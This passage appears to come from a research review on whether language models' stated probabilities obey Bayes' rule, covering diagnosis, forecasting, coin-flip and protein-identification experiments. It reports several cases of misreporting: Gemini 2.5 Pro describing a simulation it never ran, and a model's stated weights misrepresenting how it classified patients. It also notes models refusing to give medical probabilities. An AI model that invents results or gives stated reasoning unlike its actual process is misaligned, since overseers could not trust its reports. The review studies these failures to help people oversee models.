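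*Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2026) repeated the comparison with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The two studies report only probabilities, but implied likelihood ratios can be calculated from them. The models' ratios below come from their median answers, so they are rougher than the clinicians' ratios, which Morgan and colleagues calculated for each clinician.

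| | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: prior | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Positive chest X-ray: ratio | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Breast cancer: prior | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Positive mammogram: ratio | 13–33 | 44 | 6 | 10 |
| Heart disease: prior | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Positive stress test: ratio | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Urinary infection: prior | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 15% |
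| Positive urine culture: ratio | 9 | 9 | 26 | 51 |

GPT-4 estimated the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 7.8%, within the reference range of 3–9%. But its prior was about five times too high and its implied likelihood ratio was less than half the correct value. These errors cancelled out, so checking only the final probability would have missed them. With the same prior and a correct likelihood ratio, the estimate would have been between 16% and 32%.

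o1-preview improved on GPT-4 most clearly in the stress test case. GPT-4 started with a reasonable prior but raised its estimate from 2.5% to 69%, while o1-preview raised its estimate from 5% to 11%, almost exactly what the evidence supports. On the other cases, o1-preview was about as accurate as GPT-4. After the positive urine culture, its average error was 78 points, compared with 62 for the clinicians. This experiment is therefore an exception to Brodeur and colleagues' claim of superhuman performance in every experiment.

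Both models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

### Priors from patient records

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, used the records of 660 real hospital patients rather than made-up cases. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, about sepsis, abnormal heart rhythm and heart failure. They tested both the probabilities the models stated and the token probabilities for "yes" and "no".

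Neither method did much better than guessing at telling patients with a condition from those without it. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a patient with the condition than to one without it, where guessing scores 50%. Stated probabilities scored 50.9% on average and token probabilities 49.9%. The token probabilities themselves were always between 32.3% and 33.7%, regardless of the patient or condition.

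An ordinary statistical classifier trained on the same kind of records did better on all three conditions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier could learn that 43% of these patients had sepsis, and the language models could not. Not knowing the local base rate would explain the language models' poor calibration, but not why they couldn't tell sicker patients from healthier ones.

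The stated probabilities were also unstable. Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01 when the description included the patient's sex. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity nearly matched the ordinary classifier for sepsis. The models may therefore have held useful information that was missing from their stated probabilities, although the new classifier may only have recovered the laboratory values from the activity.

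A model's answers can respond to base rates even if it never states one. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a radiology quiz and asked for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. They varied the description of the setting but supplied no numerical priors. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 64.9% of cases when the prompt described no setting. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are common, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt described a primary care clinic, where rare diseases are seldom seen.

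A change of prior should push the answers in that direction. In one case, a woman with an intrauterine device had a rare pelvic infection, which the model listed only when told that the case was a quiz. But the quiz prompt mostly improved the alternative diagnoses. The accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis rose from 57.8% to 60.2%, which could easily be chance. The study didn't collect probabilities, so it can't show whether the model combined the setting with the evidence in the right proportion.

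### Script concordance tests

Medical educators can use script concordance tests to assess updating without percentages. Each question presents a case and a possible diagnosis, then adds a new finding. The test-taker rates how far the finding should shift the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), which is in effect a rough likelihood ratio. Examiners compare the rating with those of a panel of experts.

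*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* tested four models on 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%, and o1-preview scored 58.5%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the ten question sets, but didn't reach the level of senior trainees or qualified specialists. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the shortfall to overconfidence.

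In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) built a harder version from real emergency room notes. They have since tested newer models on it, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model receives the evidence for each of the 194 cases in stages, and at each stage it scores the new finding and ranks the competing diagnoses. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69 for their updates, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the doctors and 1 is perfect agreement. The eighth, the small model Phi-4, scored 0.54.

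That result is hard to judge because two emergency physicians who scored the cases independently gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. The final rankings allow a better comparison. The two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. GPT-5.2's correlation with the agreed ranking was 0.63, or 0.84 when the model could read a physician's explanation of each finding.

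The models were much better at keeping their own judgments consistent. Whenever GPT-5.2 scored a finding as evidence for or against a diagnosis, it moved that diagnosis in the matching direction in its ranking. Most of the other models did so at least 97% of the time, except Phi-4 (92%) and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (87%), which also gave many more such scores. A model's updates can therefore be consistent even when emergency physicians would dispute them. In one case, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 got the right final diagnosis after several steps that the physicians considered wrong.

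Longer reasoning didn't help in either study. GPT-5.2 did no better with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse.

Models may be particularly weak at the start of a case, when a doctor would set a prior. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested 21 models on 29 cases presented step by step, and Mass General Brigham's *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* reports that they named final diagnoses well but struggled when they had little information. But doctors also struggle at that stage. In Brodeur and colleagues' study of 79 emergency patients, the reasoning model o1 had its largest lead over two physicians at the first assessment, when it found the diagnosis in 66% of cases and the physicians found it in 54% and 48%.

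### What accuracy on written cases leaves open

These comparisons all depend on the accuracy of their reference values. Morgan and colleagues' panel chose its figures by consensus, from studies of varying quality. Its post-test figures follow from its priors by Bayes' rule, so a mistaken prior would make all three reference values for that case wrong. In the pneumonia case, clinicians, GPT-4 and o1-preview all gave priors of 70–80%, about twice the panel's. The clinicians and models may share a bias, since models are trained on what doctors write, but the panel's range may also be too low for a patient with such typical symptoms.

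The correct answer in the urinary case depends on how infection is defined. The patient has foul-smelling urine but no pain, and doctors now classify bacteria without symptoms as a separate condition from an infection. Someone who answers 90% after a positive culture may be correctly estimating the chance that bacteria are present. Morgan and colleagues also reduced every test to positive or negative, but a real scan can be slightly or strikingly abnormal, and those results have very different likelihood ratios.

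Even with perfect reference values, accuracy wouldn't show how a model reached its estimate. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a program that counts how often a diagnosis appears in a huge collection of text, and how often each of the patient's symptoms appears near it. It combines the counts with Bayes' rule, as if the symptoms were independent, and does no medical reasoning. On 719 exam questions with five options each, the program got 46.7% right, and OLMo, a small language model trained on the same text, got 44.1%. Their correct answers overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, so the similar scores probably came from different methods. Stronger models score far higher on such exams, but their accuracy doesn't show how they reached their answers either.

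Researchers can vary a written case to see what the answer depends on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* uses diagnosis tasks to compare stated beliefs with choices. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) compares a model's stated weights with its classifications. The Geneva score estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung before any test. It gives points for findings such as cancer (2) or a previous clot (3), and the total puts the patient at low, intermediate or high risk. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 how much each finding should count, without naming the score, and the model gave the exact published points all 20 times.

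The researchers then asked the model to classify all 384 possible patients. When the prompt listed every finding as present or absent, the model agreed with the score for only 42% of patients and rated about a quarter of the high-risk ones as low-risk. When the prompt listed only the findings that were present and noted that the rest were absent, agreement rose to 63%. An overseer who had asked the model for the weights would have received an entirely correct list, but it would have been a poor guide to how the model classified patients.

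The researchers never told the model to use the score, and they asked for a one-word answer, so it usually wrote out no calculation. The score is also an imperfect measure of these patients' risk, and a model might reasonably weigh the findings differently. But in 2–3% of the comparisons where one patient had all of the other's findings plus at least one more, the model put the patient with more risk factors in a lower category, which no set of positive weights can explain.

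## Experiments on whether stated numbers obey Bayes' rule

Researchers have tested many language models for coherence. Some conclude that models break Bayes' rule, and others that models follow it closely. The experiments differ in several ways, but the easiest difference to miss is how researchers get the probability. Some ask the model to write a number, while others read the model's token probabilities.

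Li and colleagues tried both methods on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode switched off. They asked the model whether a label applied to a text, and separately whether it did not apply, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. The sum was off by an average of 29 percentage points with token probabilities and 12 points when the model wrote its probabilities. The token probabilities added up to about 74% on average, and the stated probabilities to about 105%. With token probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A coherence score therefore depends on how the probabilities are obtained as well as on the model.

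### Separate chats and a single chat

Filbry and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests. They started with 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules:

- An event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 100%.
- A broad event must be at least as probable as a narrower event that it includes.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

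Three models were asked to write a single number for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma-4-31B, both from Google, can reason before they answer, but Qwen-2.5-32B, an older open model, can't.

When every question had its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios, for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave these answers:

| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
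|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Will at least 70% of Donbass be under Russian control when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will at least 75% be? | 80% |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

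In the last pair, moving from 3% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 3.6, a larger change than swollen legs justify when diagnosing heart failure. An overseer who took the prior from one chat and the posterior from another could mistake a change of wording for evidence.

The researchers then asked the same questions in a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers. Gemini now broke the rules in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30. Qwen's rate also fell sharply, but Filbry and colleagues describe only the stronger models as mostly coherent.

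The figure of more than half overstates how bad the answers from separate chats were. The researchers counted every deviation equally, so a pair that added up to 101% would have failed just like the Taiwan pair, which added up to 123%. They also left some randomness in the answers, so some violations are probably noise. For the rule about broad and narrow events, they asked about six thresholds and counted a single reversal among the 15 possible pairs as a failure. A few of the "same event" pairs also describe slightly different events. In one, the first question is whether Nvidia's share price will close below $100, and the second is whether it will dip under $100, which can happen without the price closing there. But strict counting can't explain errors as large as the Taiwan one.

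Frontier models seem to give stable answers to some kinds of question. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, while models with extra training on a narrow task often did. A model can presumably favor the same answer each time and still vary the percentage it attaches. Zhu and Griffiths found that models' repeated estimates for the same event varied most when the event had an intermediate probability, as people's estimates do.

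### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models move their probabilities by the right amount when evidence arrives. They built ProteinWorld, a set of laboratory problems in which the model has to identify a protein. The prompt supplies the prior for each protein, describes how its properties vary, and reports the results of experiments. The model then writes its posterior for every protein. The proteins are invented, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The prompt also contains everything the researchers need to calculate the correct posterior.

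In one example, four proteins each started with a probability of 25%, and one test result ruled out two of them almost completely. The correct posteriors for the remaining two were 96.7% and 3.3%. When Gemma-4-31B had to answer immediately, it gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the right protein first, but its numbers imply a likelihood ratio of 1.8 between the two, while the correct ratio was about 29. With reasoning switched on, it gave the correct figures to three decimal places.

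The full experiment tested five open models on problems with eight proteins and up to six laboratory results. Without reasoning, all five drifted far from the correct posteriors. By the end, they gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. Three of the models also have a reasoning mode, and turning it on brought their errors close to zero, however many results they had to combine. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or came from running out of space for reasoning before finishing the calculation. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

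This is good evidence that reasoning helps, because the models, the task and the method of asking stayed the same. But the models showed only that they could do the calculation. A stated update also requires estimating the inputs, and here, as in the clinic case, the prompt supplied the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods.

Filbry and colleagues' other updating test, the game of 20 Questions, comes closer to estimation. The model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers and rates how well each candidate fits the answers so far. No official figures exist for how likely a "yes" is for each animal and question, so the researchers asked the model for those probabilities separately. They then combined them by Bayes' rule and compared the result with the model's ratings. This tests whether the ratings are consistent with the model's own probabilities, even if those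 probabilities are inaccurate.

Reasoning improved all three models here too, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. However, the researchers read token probabilities when reasoning was off and used the models' stated numbers when it was on. Some of the improvement could come from this change of method, which made a large difference in Li and colleagues' test.

### Simulations that never ran

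In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the proteins' properties depend on one another and no formula gives the likelihoods. The usual way to estimate them is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random cases and averages how well each fits the evidence. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro these problems but no way to run code.

The model set up the problem correctly and identified Monte Carlo simulation as the right method, since no formula would solve it. Google's summary of the model's reasoning then describes drawing samples and obtaining "a reliable estimate", but the model gave its final probabilities without running any simulation. The table compares its answers in one example with those it gave under two other conditions.

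| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Able to run code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

Telling the model not to simulate stopped it from inventing results, but it then oversimplified, often treating the average value of a property as the value for every molecule. As a result, it ruled out two proteins that should have had a combined probability of 42%. This error is particularly harmful at the start of a long investigation, because later evidence can't raise a probability of zero. When it could use code, the model wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and it performed about as well as the ideal reasoner across the full set of hard problems.

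The invented simulation could easily fool an overseer, because the written steps describe the right method and the residual is zero if the invented likelihoods multiply out to the stated posterior. A better check is whether the model had a tool for running code and whether its use appears in the logs. Gemma-4-31B avoided this failure. It recognised that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind the newest models.

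### Updates read from token probabilities

Most other studies of updating don't ask for stated numbers. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, used a well-known dataset of diabetes diagnoses. They wanted stated probabilities, but the models often refused, probably because of safety training about medical advice. The team instead asked for a one-letter answer, T for diabetic or F for not, and used the probability the model assigned to the letter.

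For each patient, the researchers showed the model a random selection of measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and obtained its prior probability of diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements in the same conversation and obtained a posterior. They also obtained the model's likelihoods for the new measurements with and without diabetes, and used these with the prior to calculate what the posterior should have been.

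In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, all seven models stated posteriors that were far from the ones calculated with Bayes' rule. The average squared gap was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A squared gap of 0.06 corresponds to a typical difference of about 24 percentage points, and 0.25 to 50 points. The other six included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so size and general ability didn't guarantee consistency.

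Pal and colleagues also compared the probabilities with the real diagnoses. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior predicted diabetes less accurately than the prior did, even though the model had more information by then. This finding is harder to dismiss than the mismatch with Bayes' rule, because it doesn't depend on the likelihoods, which are difficult to judge for an exact set of measurements. In those six models, the posterior calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods was also more accurate than the posterior it gave directly. That favours asking for the parts and doing the multiplication outside the model, at least when the model must answer in one letter. (The paper's betting experiments concern decisions.)

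Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, used a more forgiving measure. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between two quantities, each calculated for many pairs of rival claims and pieces of evidence:

expected update = log(likelihood ratio)

observed update = log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds)

The researchers calculated each prior, likelihood and posterior from token probabilities in a separate run. They tested models of up to about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count roughly indicates its size) from five families. These models had been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots.

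The correlation ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and rose steadily with model size. But correlation doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size. A model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The models did update too little. Even in the best case, the observed updates grew only 0.48 times as fast as the expected ones, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would typically have changed the odds by a factor of about 2.4. Between 24% and 36% of updates went in the wrong direction.

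Imran and colleagues suspect that their choice of evidence partly explains the shortfall, since the evidence sentences were much less probable than the claims. They also aren't sure that the probability of a sentence measures belief in it. They cite an earlier study that found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggest that its measure, based on the size of the errors, may have penalised GPT-4 for being more confident.

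### Coin flips

Coin flips allow a simpler test because the correct answer is easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads when the prompt included no earlier flips. Models without chatbot training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt specified how often the coin landed on heads. Models with chatbot training followed the prompt better but still favoured heads.

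Showing the models example flips worked better than giving them instructions. Adding three flips to the prompt brought the models much closer to the correct probabilities, but even 100 flips didn't make them fully accurate. The researchers then used a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. The models' probabilities followed the general shape of a Bayesian update, and in some cases matched it almost perfectly once the researchers gave older flips less weight. With a discount of 0.9 per flip, for example, a flip from ten steps ago would have about 35% of the weight of the newest.

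Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from bad priors rather than bad updating. This fits the clinical studies, in which priors also caused some of the largest errors. But the researchers chose the discount that best fitted each model, which made a close match more likely. The coin also did change during the experiment, and discounting would be reasonable for someone who thought it might.

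Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, repeated the test with coins that didn't change, on seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of between 3 and 70 billion parameters. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next one and read the token probabilities. A reasoner who starts with no opinion about the coin should give heads a probability of

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

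which is 70% after six heads in eight flips. The models usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, and large ones often went too far, approaching 0 or 100% when the correct answer was much more moderate.

The large models' results may have a less worrying explanation. If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for the next flip is always heads. A model trained to give the best answer might therefore put nearly all its token probability on "heads" without treating heads as certain. The same problem could affect the one-letter diabetes answers. Asking "How likely is heads?" and letting the model write a number would avoid this problem.

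*BayesBench* also includes a task in which the model must infer a film viewer's type from their ratings and then predict their rating of another film. Larger models were generally better at identifying the type. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the Bayesian answer and 100 is the worst possible, their error fell from about 61 for the smallest models to 45 for the largest. But their error in predicting the rating rose with size, from 28 for the smallest Llama model to 53 for the largest, and it reached 66 for the largest Qwen model. The Bayesian reference had more detailed information about each type than the models did, which could explain some of the error but not why it grew with size. An overseer who checked only whether the model had identified the viewer's type correctly would have missed the worse predictions.

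In a medical task, the models judged how urgently a patient needed care. Five of the seven put 5 to 17 percentage points less probability on the right level of urgency after talking with a simulated patient than after reading the same facts.

Models appear to update less well in poker than in the coin experiments. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 judgements from Llama-3.1-70B about an opponent's cards. The model severely neglected the base rate, giving weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). So bad priors can't fully explain models' errors, at least in a game where the evidence includes an opponent's strategy.

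### Do models entrench their first opinion?

A model's beliefs can also drift while it reasons, without any new outside evidence. He et al. tested for this with the Martingale Score described earlier, where a positive score indicates entrenchment. The score is based on a second model's reading of the first model's reasoning, not on stated numbers or token probabilities.

Six models were tested on forecasts, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt had a positive score. The three exceptions all came from prompts that told the model to stick to its first opinion, which suggests that these prompts didn't always work as intended.

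The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score is for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can add up over many steps. Asking the models to think critically only lowered the overall average from 0.075 to 0.072. Having two copies of a model debate each other may work better for forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative, though none differed clearly from zero.

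Noise in the second model's judgements probably doesn't fully explain the effect, because random errors in measuring the first opinion would push the score down, and human raters broadly agreed with the second model. But the way models write could produce the same pattern. If they tend to begin cautiously and end with a firm conclusion, a reader will see growing confidence in whichever side the model favours, even if the probabilities it would state hadn't changed. Asking for a number at both points would help distinguish this from a change in those probabilities.

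He and colleagues found that higher Martingale Scores went with less accurate forecasts. With no entrenchment, the models' Brier scores were slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always guessing 50%, and at a Martingale Score of 0.04 they were worse. The researchers found no such link for conferences' decisions on papers, perhaps because those decisions are partly arbitrary.

DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the study, had a positive score in all nine of its step-by-step tests. Long reasoning may therefore correct a model's arithmetic without preventing it from becoming more confident in its first opinion.

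### Why the results conflict

These experiments used different models and different methods, so they could all be correct.

| Experiment | Where the probability came from | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filbry and colleagues, separate chats | Stated number | Two with reasoning, one without | Often incoherent |
| Filbry and colleagues, single chat | Stated number | The same three | Stronger two mostly coherent |
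| Filbry and colleagues, simple protein problems | Stated numbers | Five open models | Poor without reasoning, near exact with it |
| Pal and colleagues, diabetes | Token probability of one letter | Seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Poor |
| Imran and colleagues, claims and evidence | Token probability of a phrase | Small models without chatbot training | Mostly right direction, too small |
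| Gupta and colleagues, changing coin | Token probability of "heads" | Small open models | Close, with older flips discounted |
| Samanta and colleagues, fixed coin | Token probability of "heads" | Seven open models | Right direction, wrong size |

Differences in reasoning are the best-supported explanation for the conflict, because the protein experiment varied reasoning and kept everything else the same. Most of the studies that read token probabilities didn't let the model write out any reasoning before it answered. People would probably also do badly on the clinic problem if they had to answer instantly.

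Newer models also seem to do better, though it is hard to tell whether this is due to their age or their ability to reason. In the game 20 Questions, an earlier system called BED-LLM asked a model only for small judgments, such as how likely a "yes" would be if the answer were a particular animal, and combined them with ordinary code. It outperformed older models playing on their own. When Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with current open reasoning models, BED-LLM no longer had a consistent advantage.

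The task matters because some experiments supply the inputs and others make the model estimate them. Models did best on problems with complete instructions, such as the simple protein ones, and badly on diabetes, poker and forecasts made in separate chats. But the experiments that required estimation often also used older models or one-letter answers, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the task.

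Researchers also apply different standards. Imran and colleagues could fairly report that larger models are more consistent with Bayes' rule, because the correlation rose with size. A researcher who measured the size of the updates could fairly criticize the same models, whose updates were less than half as large as they should be. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) qualify their verdict in the title *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, and that qualification fits most of this evidence.

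Current reasoning models will therefore probably get the arithmetic of a simple stated update right, especially if they can run code. This makes the residual less useful as a warning sign, since errors are more likely to be in the prior and the likelihoods.

### Belief or agreement with the page

When a model's stated numbers are coherent within a single chat, they may all reflect one stable estimate, or the model may be generating new numbers to fit the ones already in the chat. An overseer could not tell which from the chat alone.

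Vitali and Banaji (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence on this question in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, although they mainly studied whether models condemn people for inferences the models make themselves. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models stated how likely each person was to be the doctor before (the prior) and after (the posterior) learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. They also stated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery (the likelihoods). Each session took place in a single conversation.

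In half of the sessions, the likelihoods came first, and Claude gave a posterior of exactly 100% in all 210 of them. When the likelihoods came last, its median posterior was 95%. The order also had a large effect on GPT-4o and a smaller one on people who did the same task in an earlier study.

In at least 99% of the trials, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were literally true, anyone who performs surgery would have to be the doctor, whatever the prior, so Bayes' rule requires Claude's posterior of 100%. When Claude stated the posterior first, it typically wrote something like 95% and then contradicted that number by saying that no nurse performs surgery. Putting the likelihoods first made the answers more coherent, but not clearly better, since a posterior of 100% leaves no room for a mistaken report or a nurse who assisted in an operation.

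If Claude had held a settled opinion, the order shouldn't have mattered this much. Filbry and colleagues similarly think, based on their forecasting questions, that models can apply the rules of probability but don't carry the same beliefs from one conversation to another, and that seeing earlier answers is enough to make later ones consistent with them. They propose keeping an explicit record of the model's current probabilities and supplying it in each new conversation, which would also let people inspect those probabilities.

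A model's own answers can stabilise its probabilities even when it doesn't state them. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tracked token probabilities on multiple-choice questions while a model answered the same question repeatedly with its previous answers in context. The probabilities drifted at first and then settled into a coherent pattern, and they settled sooner when the prompt already contained an answer. One would expect this if much of the coherence came from the text in the model's context.

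Models could still have opinions to report despite these results, since people also show order effects and still have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of the beliefs that best predict a model's choices, particularly in highly capable models. A model might have a rough opinion, such as "probably the doctor", and settle on an exact percentage only when it has to write one. The numbers already in the chat would then influence the percentage much more than they influence the opinion.

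An overseer can test this by changing the model's stated prior in the chat history before asking for the posterior. Suppose the model estimates a prior of 10% for a disease, and the overseer changes it to 30%. With a likelihood ratio of 6, a model that simply computes from the numbers in the chat will answer 72%, while a model with a stable estimate of its own should object to the 30% or answer close to 40%.

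## Experiments on whether writing out the update improves the answer

Asking a model to write out its updates could be worthwhile if it makes the model's answers more accurate, even if the written updates reveal nothing about how the model reasons. Researchers have looked for this benefit by rewording prompts, having a program do the arithmetic, and training models to update correctly.

### Prompts for forecasting

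Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that would be settled in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of 37 other prompts changed or added an instruction, and the researchers measured how much the Brier score changed.

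With the base-rate prompt, the model had to consider how often similar events had happened in the past, then adjust that figure to the case. With the Bayesian prompt, it had to write out more of the update, starting from a prior, giving a new posterior after each piece of information, and finishing with a final posterior. It didn't have to state any likelihood ratios.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simple average | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
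|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 13.4 points |
| "Out of 100 similar cases" | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 points |

The Bayesian prompt raised the Brier score, so it made forecasts worse. The loss was large for these models, whose average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. A rise of 0.03 would erase most or all of their advantage over always answering 50%. The gains from base rates were small, and in the main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and models, they could easily have been due to chance. They were statistically significant only in the simpler analysis.

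The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts of the 38 prompts. But step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts away from 50% too, without making them less accurate, so extreme forecasts alone can't explain the Bayesian prompt's lower accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models copied the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it.

A lack of evidence may also have contributed. The prompts supplied the question but no news, so any "new information" had to come from the model's memory. One question was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier, which gives a forecaster very little to update on. A model that lists considerations anyway and adjusts its probability after each can easily become overconfident, especially if it counts the same weak argument more than once.

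A second study added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. It didn't repeat the Bayesian prompt but included a related one written by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The model gave odds for the event, thought of two or three related statements, gave new odds assuming each was true, and then settled on a final answer. This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023 and was the only one of the 18 new prompts with an effect clearly different from zero.

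That prompt doesn't require the model to state how likely the related statements are, and this flaw may explain the result. Suppose the model gives a peace deal a 10% chance, or 60% if the two leaders meet. If a meeting is very unlikely, the 60% should hardly affect the forecast, and the original 10% should already account for the chance of a meeting. If the model instead picks a number between the two, its forecast will be far too high. Forecasts made with this prompt did average 50%, while the six models' averages over all the prompts were between 41.5% and 44.8%.

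The reasoning models responded to the prompts much as the others did, but both are now old. Current models make far fewer arithmetic errors, so they may handle the Bayesian prompt better. But arithmetic probably wasn't the main problem, and more reasoning doesn't reliably improve the estimates that go into the calculation. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, 2026) reports that larger models do better but extra reasoning doesn't always help. The models it tested did well on commonly discussed topics but poorly on specialised health data.

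### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards proposed Probabilistic Information Processing systems, in which people judged the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and a machine combined the ratios by Bayes' rule. Edwards thought people could judge a single piece of evidence reasonably well but tended to change their minds too little when they combined many pieces in their heads.

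In *BIRD* (2024), a language model does the human part, listing the factors that bear on a question and making rough judgements about them. A program uses these judgements to fit a Bayesian network (a set of linked variables with probabilities attached) and calculates the answer. The resulting probabilities were 30% better than the ones the model gave directly.

A closer equivalent of Edwards's systems comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*. For a question with a fixed list of possible answers, their system works like this:

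1. An agent searches for evidence, and the collection is then closed.
2. The program works out the prior from historical data if a reliable series exists. If not, the model estimates the prior in a chat that contains no evidence.
3. The model judges each item of evidence in a separate chat, where it sees the question and that item but no other evidence and no running total. It labels how well the item supports each possible answer, and the program converts the labels into likelihoods.
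4. The model also identifies where each item originally came from. If several items have the same origin, the program keeps only one of them.
5. The program combines the prior and the likelihoods into a posterior. It then leaves out each item in turn and recalculates, to show how much that item mattered.

To illustrate the last step, suppose a patient has a 10% prior probability of a condition and two independent findings with likelihood ratios of 6 and 3. The posterior is 67%. Removing only the first finding would lower it to 25%, a drop of 42 percentage points, and removing only the second would lower it to 40%, a drop of 27. The two drops add up to 69 points, more than the total rise of 57, because each finding raises the probability more when the other is present. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat them as shares of the total.

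The fourth step covers three doctors' notes that all mention the same scan. It wouldn't catch findings from different sources that overlap for other reasons, such as a history of swelling and the swollen legs seen on examination.

The researchers compared LEAP with the usual method, in which the model reads all the same evidence at once and gives a forecast. LEAP did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration, and it still did better in comparisons that controlled for access to the prior and the amount of computation.

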